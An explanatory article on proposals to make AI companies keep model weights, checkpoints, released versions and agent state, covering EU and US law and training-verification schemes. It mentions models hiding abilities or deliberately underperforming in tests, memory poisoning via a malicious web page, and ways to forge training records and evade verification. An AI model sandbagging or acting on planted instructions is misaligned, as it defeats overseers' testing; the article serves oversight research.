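# Mandatory retention and escrow of AI model checkpoints and agent state

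## What can be kept: model weights, checkpoints and agent state

Mandatory retention of AI models is a proposal to require companies by law to keep copies of the models they train and release, so that someone can examine a copy later or put it back into use. Developers already save copies for their own reasons, but a retention duty would restrict them from deleting those copies for a set time. Some proposals add escrow, in which a third party holds a copy, or the key to one, and releases it only on agreed conditions. Others also cover AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps and build up memory as they work.

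A case from 2026 illustrates what there would be to keep. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages, to make answers shorter; one later test showed a 3% drop in performance. By 20 April it had reversed or repaired all three changes.

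If an investigator had asked on 1 April for the version that ran a month before, the old model weights alone would not have helped much. The two changes live at the time were a setting and a bug in session handling, so the old weights would have shown the same faults when run inside the April product. That product also varied between users, because the changes reached different groups on different schedules. Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the complaints, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

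### The parts of a version

The investigator's request would have to cover everything that shapes the system's behaviour. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the software behind an AI product from raw data to finished answer, and most of the parts in this table come from its inventory.

| Part | What it does | What happens if it is the wrong one |
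|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | It is a different model |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input | The numbers no longer match those the model learned |
| Adapter, if there is one | Adds a small set of extra weights for a particular task | It works only with the exact base model it came from |
| Serving code | Runs the model's arithmetic on the chips and routes requests to it | Answers can change though the weights do not |
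| Sampling and reasoning settings | Fix how much chance enters the choice of words and how long the model reasons | Quality and consistency shift |
| System prompt and templates | Give the model its standing instructions | Tone, length and competence shift |
| Filters | Block or rewrite what goes in and what comes out | Users see answers that the old product would have stopped, or the reverse |
| Tool settings | Declare which outside services the model can call, and how | The system loses abilities or gains them |
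| Retrieval index | Finds documents for the model to draw on | The model answers from other material |
| Agent's memory | Carries facts and instructions from one session to the next | The agent acts on a different past |

Serving code is on the list because it can change a model's answers. In August and September 2025 users noticed that Claude's answers had become erratic. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic had found three separate bugs in its infrastructure, routing and compilation, on a service that ran across three hardware platforms. OpenAI had a smaller case a year later. According to its *Changelog* (2026), on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an error in image encoding that had weakened two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models' names stayed the same, but their results on images improved, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Providers also sometimes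 store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can alter answers without changing the model's name.

Cesarano and Monperrus consider versioning good if an operator can "identify, reconstruct, and roll back any past deployed configuration". They find that AI systems mostly fall short because no file records which parts belong together. For example, if someone replaces the model used to encode documents for an index, the index still returns results, but they are worse, and no error message appears.

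Different companies also often hold different parts of a system. The provider develops the model or system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented model holds its own prompts, filters and index and can restore last month's copies of them, but it cannot restore last month's model if the provider has replaced it. A retention duty that binds only the provider or only the deployer may therefore preserve only part of a version.

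### Weights, checkpoints and training state

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which way to move each weight, and moves it a little. The weights and the model's code together determine what the model does. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training or further tuning.

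The rule that moves the weights, the optimizer, has stored values of its own. The common choice for language models, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. One, *m*, averages the recent gradients, which are the directions and sizes of the suggested moves. The other, *v*, averages their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

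where *w* is the weight and *η* sets the general pace. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves quickly, and one whose gradients jump about moves slowly. Somebody who restarts from the weights alone has lost *m* and *v*, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training may then resume with large spikes or noisy updates.

Training state is a checkpoint plus what a developer needs to resume training from it, such as the optimizer's values, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. It is much larger than the weights alone. Storing two extra numbers for each weight at the same precision triples the size. Many developers compute with 16-bit weights while the optimizer holds a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit averages, which raises the total from 2 bytes per weight to 14. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that the optimizer's values make up most of what developers save.

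Training software saves a checkpoint in one of two ways, which *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes. In a synchronous save, training halts while the software copies everything from the accelerator chips to the host computer's main memory and then writes it to storage. In an asynchronous save, training halts only for the copy into memory and resumes while the software writes to storage in the background. The weights and the optimizer's values change only at the update after each batch, so the natural time to copy them is between updates. A large model is split across many chips, and each chip saves its own share.

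Developers save checkpoints so that a job that crashes can resume from the last one. Once a newer checkpoint is safely stored, the older one is no longer needed for this, so a company that thinks only of crashes has little reason to keep a long series. But a deleted checkpoint can't be recreated exactly, even if the company still has the data and the code. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, tiny differences in the order of computation compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. This also limits what a hash can prove. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It can be used to check that a kept copy is the original, but not how the developer trained the model.

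Engineers who run training tend to use "checkpoint" to mean the weights and everything saved with them, but the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the word to the model's parameters, or weights. If a rule required companies only to "keep checkpoints", a company could keep the weights, discard the rest and claim to have complied.

### Released versions and agent state

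A released version is a model as the provider offered it to users, including the system prompt, filters and settings that shaped its behaviour. A product's name doesn't reliably identify a version. OpenAI lets programmers request a model by the name "chat-latest", and the company changed what that name referred to on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can change its Composer model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company retrains Composer on the reactions of live users and can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, or more than 140 times a month. "The version that ran last month" therefore doesn't identify a single version without a date, an hour and probably a user.

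Agent state is what an agent carries from one step or session to the next: memory, conversation history, open tasks, tool settings and permissions. It changes with every action, while the model's weights may stay fixed for months. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides what an agent reads and writes into four stores. The working context is the text available to the model at a given moment and the server's temporary record of having processed it. Session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory lasts across runs. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a company's systems. A rollback that restores only some of these stores is incomplete.

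An agent's persistent memory can be a collection of text files that the agent reads and edits. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a product that works this way, in which every change leaves behind an earlier version that cannot be altered. The agent's environment is harder to keep because much of it belongs to other people. *ChronoMem* (2026), a design for restoring an agent's whole memory to an earlier point, does not attempt to undo effects on outside services, so a payment the agent has sent stays sent even if the restored memory has no record of it.

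### Keeping, escrow, access and return to service

People arguing about retention often confuse four different acts: keeping a copy, placing it in escrow, giving an inspector access to it, and putting it back into service.

Keeping a copy means only that nobody deletes it. The copy may stay encrypted in the developer's own storage for years without anyone opening it. A retention duty applies to everyone it covers before any case arises. A preservation order is narrower. A court or authority tells a company to stop deleting particular material because a case may need it, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted the material.

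Escrow changes who holds the copy or the key, but it need not let the holder use the model. A well-designed arrangement might give the escrow agent a file that it cannot decrypt.

Access concerns what an inspector may do. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the inspector sends queries and reads the answers; gray-box access, which also shows some of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning; and white-box access, which includes the weights, architecture and training data. An inspector can have any of these on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and leave without a copy. A company may also give an inspector full access to its current model after deleting last year's.

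A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. Anthropic's reversal of its prompt change in April was a small rollback, and it required no escrow agent or inspector. A withdrawal takes a model out of use without specifying a replacement. An authority could order a withdrawal even if no older copy existed, but a rollback order would then be impossible to carry out.

### Audit and reversion need different material

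People want old versions mainly for audit and reversion. In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's models, records and claims to find out whether the claims are true or the company has met a standard. Reversion means returning to an earlier version because the current one is faulty or dangerous.

An auditor may want models that would be useless as products, such as half-trained checkpoints. If a finished model conceals its mistakes from testers, an auditor with a series of checkpoints can test each one, find the two between which the habit appeared, and look at what the developer was training on in that interval. Brundage and colleagues include checkpoint histories among the things a company might open to an auditor. They also include variants with few safeguards, because testers cannot tell whether a model that refuses dangerous questions could have answered them. An auditor might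 also ask for models that never reached the public. In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Such a model could be of great interest to an investigator, although users could not go back to it because it was never released.

A rollback needs one complete version of the system that can still run. It doesn't need the optimizer's values or the intermediate checkpoints, but it does need every part in the table, in versions that work together, and machines that can run them. A developer with a thousand checkpoints but no record of last month's filters and prompts would be well prepared for an audit of training but would struggle to restore last month's system.

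With agents, different purposes also require saved state from different times. If a malicious web page has planted false instructions in an agent's memory, an investigator wants the memory as it was when the agent did the damage, including the planted text, while an operator restoring the agent needs the memory from before it read the page.

An investigator who wants to re-run an incident, like the one imagined for 1 April, needs a complete working version, just as a rollback does. The investigator only has to run it on a few machines in a closed room, not for millions of users.

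### Five positions and three questions

There are five broad answers to what the law should require:

- Keep documents and logs: companies should record how they built and tested a model and what it did in use, and may delete the model itself.
- Keep training checkpoints: developers should save copies at intervals through training, so that outsiders can verify how a model came about.
- Keep released models: providers should preserve the versions they offered to users, in a condition to run again.
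- Keep agent state: providers or deployers should preserve the memory, history and permissions of agents, so that others can reconstruct what an agent did and, where possible, undo it.
- Delete what is no longer needed: companies should hold as little as they can for as short a time as they can, since thieves can steal only what exists.

A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance that released models should be preserved and training checkpoints deleted. The disagreements are about cost, security and authority. The costs include storage and the labour of keeping old software and machines able to run an old model. Security is a concern because a thief who steals the weights has most of what is needed to run the model, and each additional holder gives attackers another target. The questions of authority are who could order a return to an earlier version, on what proof, and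 who would be responsible for the harm if that version turned out to be worse.

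## Keep documents and logs: the approach of present law

Present law mostly follows the first of the five positions. It requires AI companies to write down how they built and tested a model, and sometimes to log what a system did, but it generally lets them delete the model afterwards. The European Union has the most detailed rules.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use and to 2 August 2028 for those in products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes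 significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, the architecture, the computing resources used in training, a description of the training data, test logs, test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff, and a description of relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life. An authority could learn from this file that version 3.2 replaced version 3.1 in May, why the provider made the change, and how each version scored, but it would not receive either version, because the list does not include the weights. It is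 unclear how much detail "relevant changes" requires. If a provider updated a high-risk system as often as Cursor updates its coding model, it might describe the updating process rather than each version.

*Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years. On a plain reading, the ten years start when the system goes on the market, so a provider that withdraws a system after nine years has to keep the documents for only one more. Each member state must also set conditions for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The article has no such requirement for the provider's models.

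Logs are kept for a much shorter time. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically for as long as they are in use. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an employer rents a recruitment system that runs on the provider's servers, the employer may control few of the logs. A job applicant who learns after eight months that software rejected her might find that the log of her case has been deleted, even though the system's documentation is kept for ten years.

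Two other provisions come closer to preserving the system itself. After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, so the evidence is protected only briefly.

The July amendments added the second provision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may now order a company to "retain all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. In the terms used here, this is a preservation order. The Office can issue one only for systems it supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. A file of weights is data in the ordinary sense of the word, so the Office could argue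 that its power covers weights, but the article mentions neither weights nor models.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Transparency chapter commits signatories to keep their model documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after the model's release.

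A second chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Measure 10.1 also requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures for at least ten years from release. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. These records should contain the chain of events, the model involved, and an analysis of the cause that covers the relevant inputs and outputs.

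The chapter's introduction explains that companies should collect such information in advance because, by the time a provider learns of a serious incident, the information that explains it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". A provider may also replace the model version involved before anyone connects it with the harm. But the measures that follow deal with information about the model, and none of them includes keeping the version itself.

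The appendices do not require a company to keep its models either. Appendix 4 calls for a secure internal register of every device and place where the company stores unreleased weights, which would help an investigator find a copy only if the company had kept one. The chapter's security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so the drafters evidently considered deletion a normal way to retire a model. Appendix 3 calls for reproducible evaluations, which a company can demonstrate by giving the AI Office its test data, code and a description of its methods, but anyone repeating an evaluation would still need the model.

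Appendix 2 gives providers a practical reason to keep some old models. A provider can skip certain steps, such as independent external testing, if it shows that a new model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". It must compare the two models' scores on up-to-date benchmarks. If a benchmark is newer than the reference model, somebody has to run the old model on it. A provider that has deleted the old model could rely only on tests it ran before the deletion. However, this is an incentive rather than a requirement, and it applies only to models that the provider wants to use for comparison.

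### A right to inspect weights, without a duty to keep them

The European Commission can demand much more than documents. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it evaluates general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The Commission can request access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. It can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors did.

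Article 10 gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for documents or for access to the model, restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time a case is before the EU's Court of Justice. The regulation does not require the provider to preserve the model during any of these periods.

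Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a model in January 2027. In June 2028, it replaces the model and deletes the weights. In March 2030, a former employee tells the Commission that the safety testers gave the model too little computing time and missed its skill at breaking into networks. If the alleged breach lasted as long as the model was on sale, the Commission has until June 2033 to impose a fine. A request for documents in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035, and the outer limit would be June 2038. The table lists what the Commission could expect to find in 2030.

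| Material | Rule | Position in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the architecture, tests and safety measures | Code: ten years from release | The company must keep them until January 2037 |
| Records of a serious incident in May 2027 | Code: five years from the incident or the record | The company must keep them until at least May 2032 |
| System prompt | Code: part of the report to the AI Office | The AI Office has the text from the latest report |
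| Sample test answers | Code: at least five random samples per relevant evaluation, in the same report | The AI Office has the samples |
| June 2028 logs from a recruitment system built on the model | AI Act: at least six months | They may have been gone since December 2028 |
| Weights | No retention rule | Deleted |

The Commission could still look up how much computing time the testers allowed, compare this with good practice in 2027, and question the staff. That might be enough to show that the company tested badly. But the Commission couldn't find out whether the model had the skill that the testers didn't find. Testing the successor wouldn't settle this, because it is a different model, and retraining the old one would produce different weights.

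The AI Act allows fines for failing to give the Commission access to a model, but it does not address a provider that deleted the model before anyone asked for it. A cautious company might keep its old weights to avoid a dispute over whether it can be fined. A company that expected its model to fail a new test would have an incentive to delete the weights early, and there is no retention rule to stop it. The problem is smaller for models with published weights, since other people probably have copies.

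### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but they must keep the removed information for five years. This retention duty does not extend to the models that the documents describe.

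New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Even under the stronger version, an outsider would have had full instructions for repeating the tests during the five years after a model's retirement, but no assurance that the model still existed.

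### Sector rules that name the software version

Some older rules for particular industries are more precise about software versions. EU rules on algorithmic trading require an investment firm to record what each material change to its trading software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. If an algorithm floods a market with faulty orders, the supervisor can find out which change came before the fault and who was responsible for that change.

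UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for vehicles, adds a technical check. The manufacturer must be able to identify every initial and updated version of the software in systems that need regulatory approval. It must also hold data, such as a hash, for checking that the software is unaltered. An inspector can then compute a hash from the software in a crashed car and compare it with the approved version's. This works well for cars because each car contains a copy of its software. Users of a hosted AI model never receive the weights, so if the provider deletes them, there is nothing left to check against the recorded hash.

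A similar rule for AI would still be useful. An investigator could establish exactly which version was running on a given day, and a company could not later pass off a different model as the one in question. Complying would also cost almost nothing, since a hash is a few dozen characters long.

One voluntary standard does cover model weights. The *AI Assessment Catalog* of 2023, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is a guide for companies and assessors who want to examine whether an AI application is trustworthy. It calls for developers to store a model's weights and track their versions, which suggests that at least some assessors regard stored weights as part of good record-keeping.

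### Are records enough?

There is a good case for keeping only records. They take up little space, and people can read them in ten years without the chips and software that the model needed. They are also less dangerous if stolen. A thief who steals a description of a model's architecture and test results may learn valuable trade secrets but, unlike one who steals the weights, still has to train a model.

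Most of the legal duties also require a company to do something, such as assess a risk, run a test, report an incident or inform the authorities. An investigator can usually check from dated documents whether the company did it. The weights would be of little help, because they do not show who approved a release or what the managers knew at the time. In the Claude Code case of spring 2026, for example, a dated list of changes would have helped an investigator far more than a copy of the old weights.

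The objection is that nobody can re-test a document. A test report covers only what the testers thought to check, and testing methods improve. Samwald and colleagues allow for this by requiring a provider to update its report to the AI Office if, for example, better test methods suggest that the earlier risk assessment was materially wrong. But the provider needs the model to run the better test, so once the model is gone, no one can correct the result on file. Samwald and colleagues also want evaluators to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. If researchers discovered in 2030 that a family of models had done this in 2027, the signed reports from 2027 would have accurately recorded misleading results.

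Logs have a similar limit. Suppose the rejected job applicant believes the software marked her down because of her name. The log, if it survives, may contain her application and her score. The direct way to test her claim is to submit the same application under another name, which requires the old system in working order. With logs from thousands of applicants, a statistician could compare similar people with different names and might find a pattern. That pattern could be enough to prove discrimination overall, but it would be weaker evidence about her own case. Six months of logs from a small employer might not contain enough similar applicants for the comparison.

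How serious the objection is depends on how often investigators need to know what a model would have done, rather than what the company did. They probably seldom need to know this in ordinary compliance cases, but are more likely to after a serious accident or when they suspect that the company's own tests were wrong. In those cases, the company under investigation wrote most of the evidence.

Supporters of records could answer part of this by asking for better ones. The Code now calls for the report to include at least five samples from each relevant evaluation. Providers could instead keep complete transcripts of their safety tests for ten years. Investigators could then regrade the old answers by newer standards or look for signs that the model deliberately performed below its ability, but they still couldn't test it with new questions.

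## Keep training checkpoints so that outsiders can verify a run

Like its test reports, a company's training records are weak evidence because the company wrote them. Suppose a developer states that a run used a certain amount of computing power and that the training text contained no code for breaking into networks. An inspector with only the finished weights can test what the model does, but many different training histories could have produced those weights, and the developer could have trained the model to hide an ability from testers.

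People who want developers to keep training checkpoints argue that outsiders could use them to test a company's account of how it trained a model. Training moves the weights from one checkpoint to the next by applying known rules to particular data. An inspector can therefore load one checkpoint, repeat the training that the company says came next, and check whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint.

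### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a whole inspection system around this idea (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022). A government could use it to check the companies in its territory, or rival governments could use it to check each other. Shavit assumes that a developer will break a rule if it expects to get away with it. The rule might cap the computing power of a run, forbid certain training data, or require approval for models that score above some level on a test. The system has six steps:

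1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting from the factories.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The copy holds only that chip's share of the model, or shard. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy and saves it where the developer cannot alter it.
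3. The developer keeps the shards and a "training transcript" of each run, made up of the code and settings, the random seed, the data in order of use, and full checkpoints at intervals.
4. An inspector draws chips at random from the directory, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For every hash, the developer must supply the shard that produces it and a transcript that explains how training arrived at that shard.
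6. A computing cluster that both sides trust re-runs some segments of the transcript. If the results match, the cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules and reports only the answer.

The timing is random so that a developer can't load innocent weights just before a snapshot. The hash stops the developer from substituting other weights later, since nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. One shard is enough to incriminate a run because it contains millions or billions of values that an unrelated run would almost never reproduce.

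In the earlier example under EU law, the company deleted its weights and left the Commission nothing to test. Under Shavit's scheme, the hash would still be on the chip after such a deletion, and a developer that could not produce the matching shard would fail the inspection. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

Inspectors can't tell from a shard whether it came from a huge run or a small one, so the developer would have to keep transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, including small and permitted ones. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes, but the developer would have to keep this material only until the inspectors had dealt with it. In Shavit's design that means months, rather than the ten years that EU law sets for documents.

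### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a hidden run used 5% of a company's chips. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of not being one of them, so the chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of them is 0.95^60, or about 5%. An inspector who samples 60 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the run used. This holds whether the company owns ten thousand chips or a million, as long as the hidden run used 5% of them.

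Shavit's formula also allows for chips that happened not to take a snapshot during the run, and for long runs that inspectors have several chances to catch:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-qr)},\qquad q=\frac{H}{aTC},\qquad r=1-e^{-fT_m}$$

Here *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each period of *T_m* days, and *p* is the chance of detection that the inspector wants. *H* is the amount of computation in the part of the run that breaks the rule, *a* is the amount one chip can do in a day, and *T* is the number of days that part lasts. The run needs *H/(aT)* chips. Dividing that by *C*, the number of chips the company owns, gives *q*, the share used by the hidden run, which was 5% in the example. Each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, and *r* is the chance that it took at least one during the period.

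If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, about 95% of the chips in a hidden run will hold a snapshot from it. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors then need to check 62 chips instead of 59. If the run used the same share of chips for 90 days, checking 21 chips on each of three visits would be enough.

A snapshot taken before a run reaches a limit on computing power doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the odds of detection for runs that reach at least twice the limit, and a developer that stops soon after crossing it will probably escape. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a developer avoid detection, because inspectors get more chances to catch the run. Shavit calculates that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run a hundred times as long.

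This table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check per year for a 90% chance of detection, according to Shavit, assuming Nvidia's H100 chips and a snapshot every ten days. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year.

| Operations in the run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
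| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

Very large runs are easy to catch because they occupy so many chips, but a run the size of GPT-3's would be almost impossible to police in a stock of ten million. Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system aimed at runs of about 10²⁵ operations would have to inspect about 232,000 chips a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so the estimate could easily be several times too low. More would also be needed if better training methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation.

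### Chips outside the directory

The sampling works only for chips in the directory. To address secret stockpiles, Shavit proposes counting chips at the factories, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors would record each factory's output and track the chips to their owners.

This would not cover older chips. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands, many of which lack the security features that logging needs, and governments may be unable to find them. A developer could also train on consumer graphics chips, though more slowly. Some chips in the directory would also go unlogged, because owners use the same hardware for other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Shavit accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover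 only the chips they opened to monitoring. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a joint run, but inspectors could counter this by sampling all the companies as if they were one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a complementary check called compute accounting. A data centre's operator adds up all the work that inspectors have verified and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. The sums are inexact because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. A dishonest operator could therefore claim that its chips were repeating calculations when they were training another model.

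So the scheme could make a very large secret run risky but could not rule out smaller ones. That is a serious defect in a treaty between rivals, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to know whether a known company has told the truth about a known model. The regulator could skip chip logging and require the company to keep the training transcript. The main problem would then be deciding whether the transcript is genuine.

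### A repeated run does not match exactly

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of checking a transcript by re-running pieces of it, as a way to resolve disputes over who owns a model. Someone who steals a finished model has only the final weights, while the real owner can also show the training steps that produced them. The owner saves the weights at intervals and records which data was used between saves. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the steps to the next, and accepts the segment if the result falls within a specified distance of the owner's.

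The verifier has to allow some distance between the original run and a repeat because repeated runs drift apart. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step gave a distance of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave about 0.96.

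They also tried software settings that remove some of the randomness. These reduced the error for the smaller classifier to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for the larger classifier. Saving the weights once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, worked better for the smaller classifier and did not lower accuracy.

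This drift is the best argument for keeping intermediate checkpoints, though people sometimes cite it as an objection to verification. If a developer keeps only the recipe and the final weights, no one can check whether that recipe produced those weights.

The drift also limits who can check a run. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run, though not bit for bit (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023). If a company trains on chips of its own design, the regulator might have to borrow them from the company it is investigating.

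### False records

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed how a forger can exploit a verifier's tolerance for small differences. The team, which included most of the original proof-of-learning researchers, tested earlier forgery methods from other researchers. One did not work in practice, and another worked only if the forger could choose a wide spacing between checkpoints. The team then built forgeries that passed under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier methods needed.

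One weakness was that Jia and colleagues' verifier saved effort by re-running only the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that forgeries involve big jumps. A forger who knows this can control which updates the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

Verifying a training history is harder for a regulator than for a court deciding who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, the thief lacks the real history and wants to forge one for less than the cost of training. A dishonest developer can work from the real history and might be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first. It could also try cruder tricks, such as claiming that a snapshot shows the random weights from before training began, or reporting one long run as several short ones.

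Choi and colleagues developed tests, called proof-of-training-data, for this harder case. Their main defence against an invented history is to stop the developer from choosing its starting point. The developer computes a hash of every item of training data and derives the random seed from those hashes. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one character in one document, the seed and the whole order change, so the saved checkpoints no longer fit the altered dataset. A law that relied on this defence would have to require it before training, because a company can't add it to a finished run.

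Their second tool relies on the tendency of models to memorise recent data. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they compute

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on } d$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A high value means that the model predicts the passage better than text it has never seen. If the developer's record is true, this value should be highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. To test a record, the verifier samples passages from each segment and looks for the peak.

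Choi and colleagues tried this on a small version of GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their new tests used 1% of the training data and required about 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any re-running of segments. They then simulated four kinds of cheating.

| What the developer does | What the tests found |
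|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the data used early in the second run | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of data from before it |
| Fills such a jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints lack the expected peak in memory |
| Claims to have used data that it left out | Too many passages leave no trace, even when only 5% of the data is missing |
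| Secretly trains on extra data | The memory test finds nothing, but re-running the affected segment shows a mismatch |

Secret additions are the most worrying of these because extra data is what a developer would most want to hide. The memory test can't find them, since the verifier doesn't know which passages to look for. Re-running a segment did find them in the experiment, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. If the developer spreads the extra data over much of the run, the verifier will probably find it by re-running a few random segments. If the developer puts a lot of it in one segment, the weights change by a suspiciously large amount there. A modest amount in a few segments escapes both checks, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a hidden backdoor.

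This limits some suggested uses of stored checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a trust that would license public data to AI developers and ask them for encrypted checkpoints, to check that they had trained on nothing else. On Choi and colleagues' evidence, the trust could probably catch a developer that had first trained on a large private collection, but not one that had added a few hundred pirated books. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes the problem of proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset.

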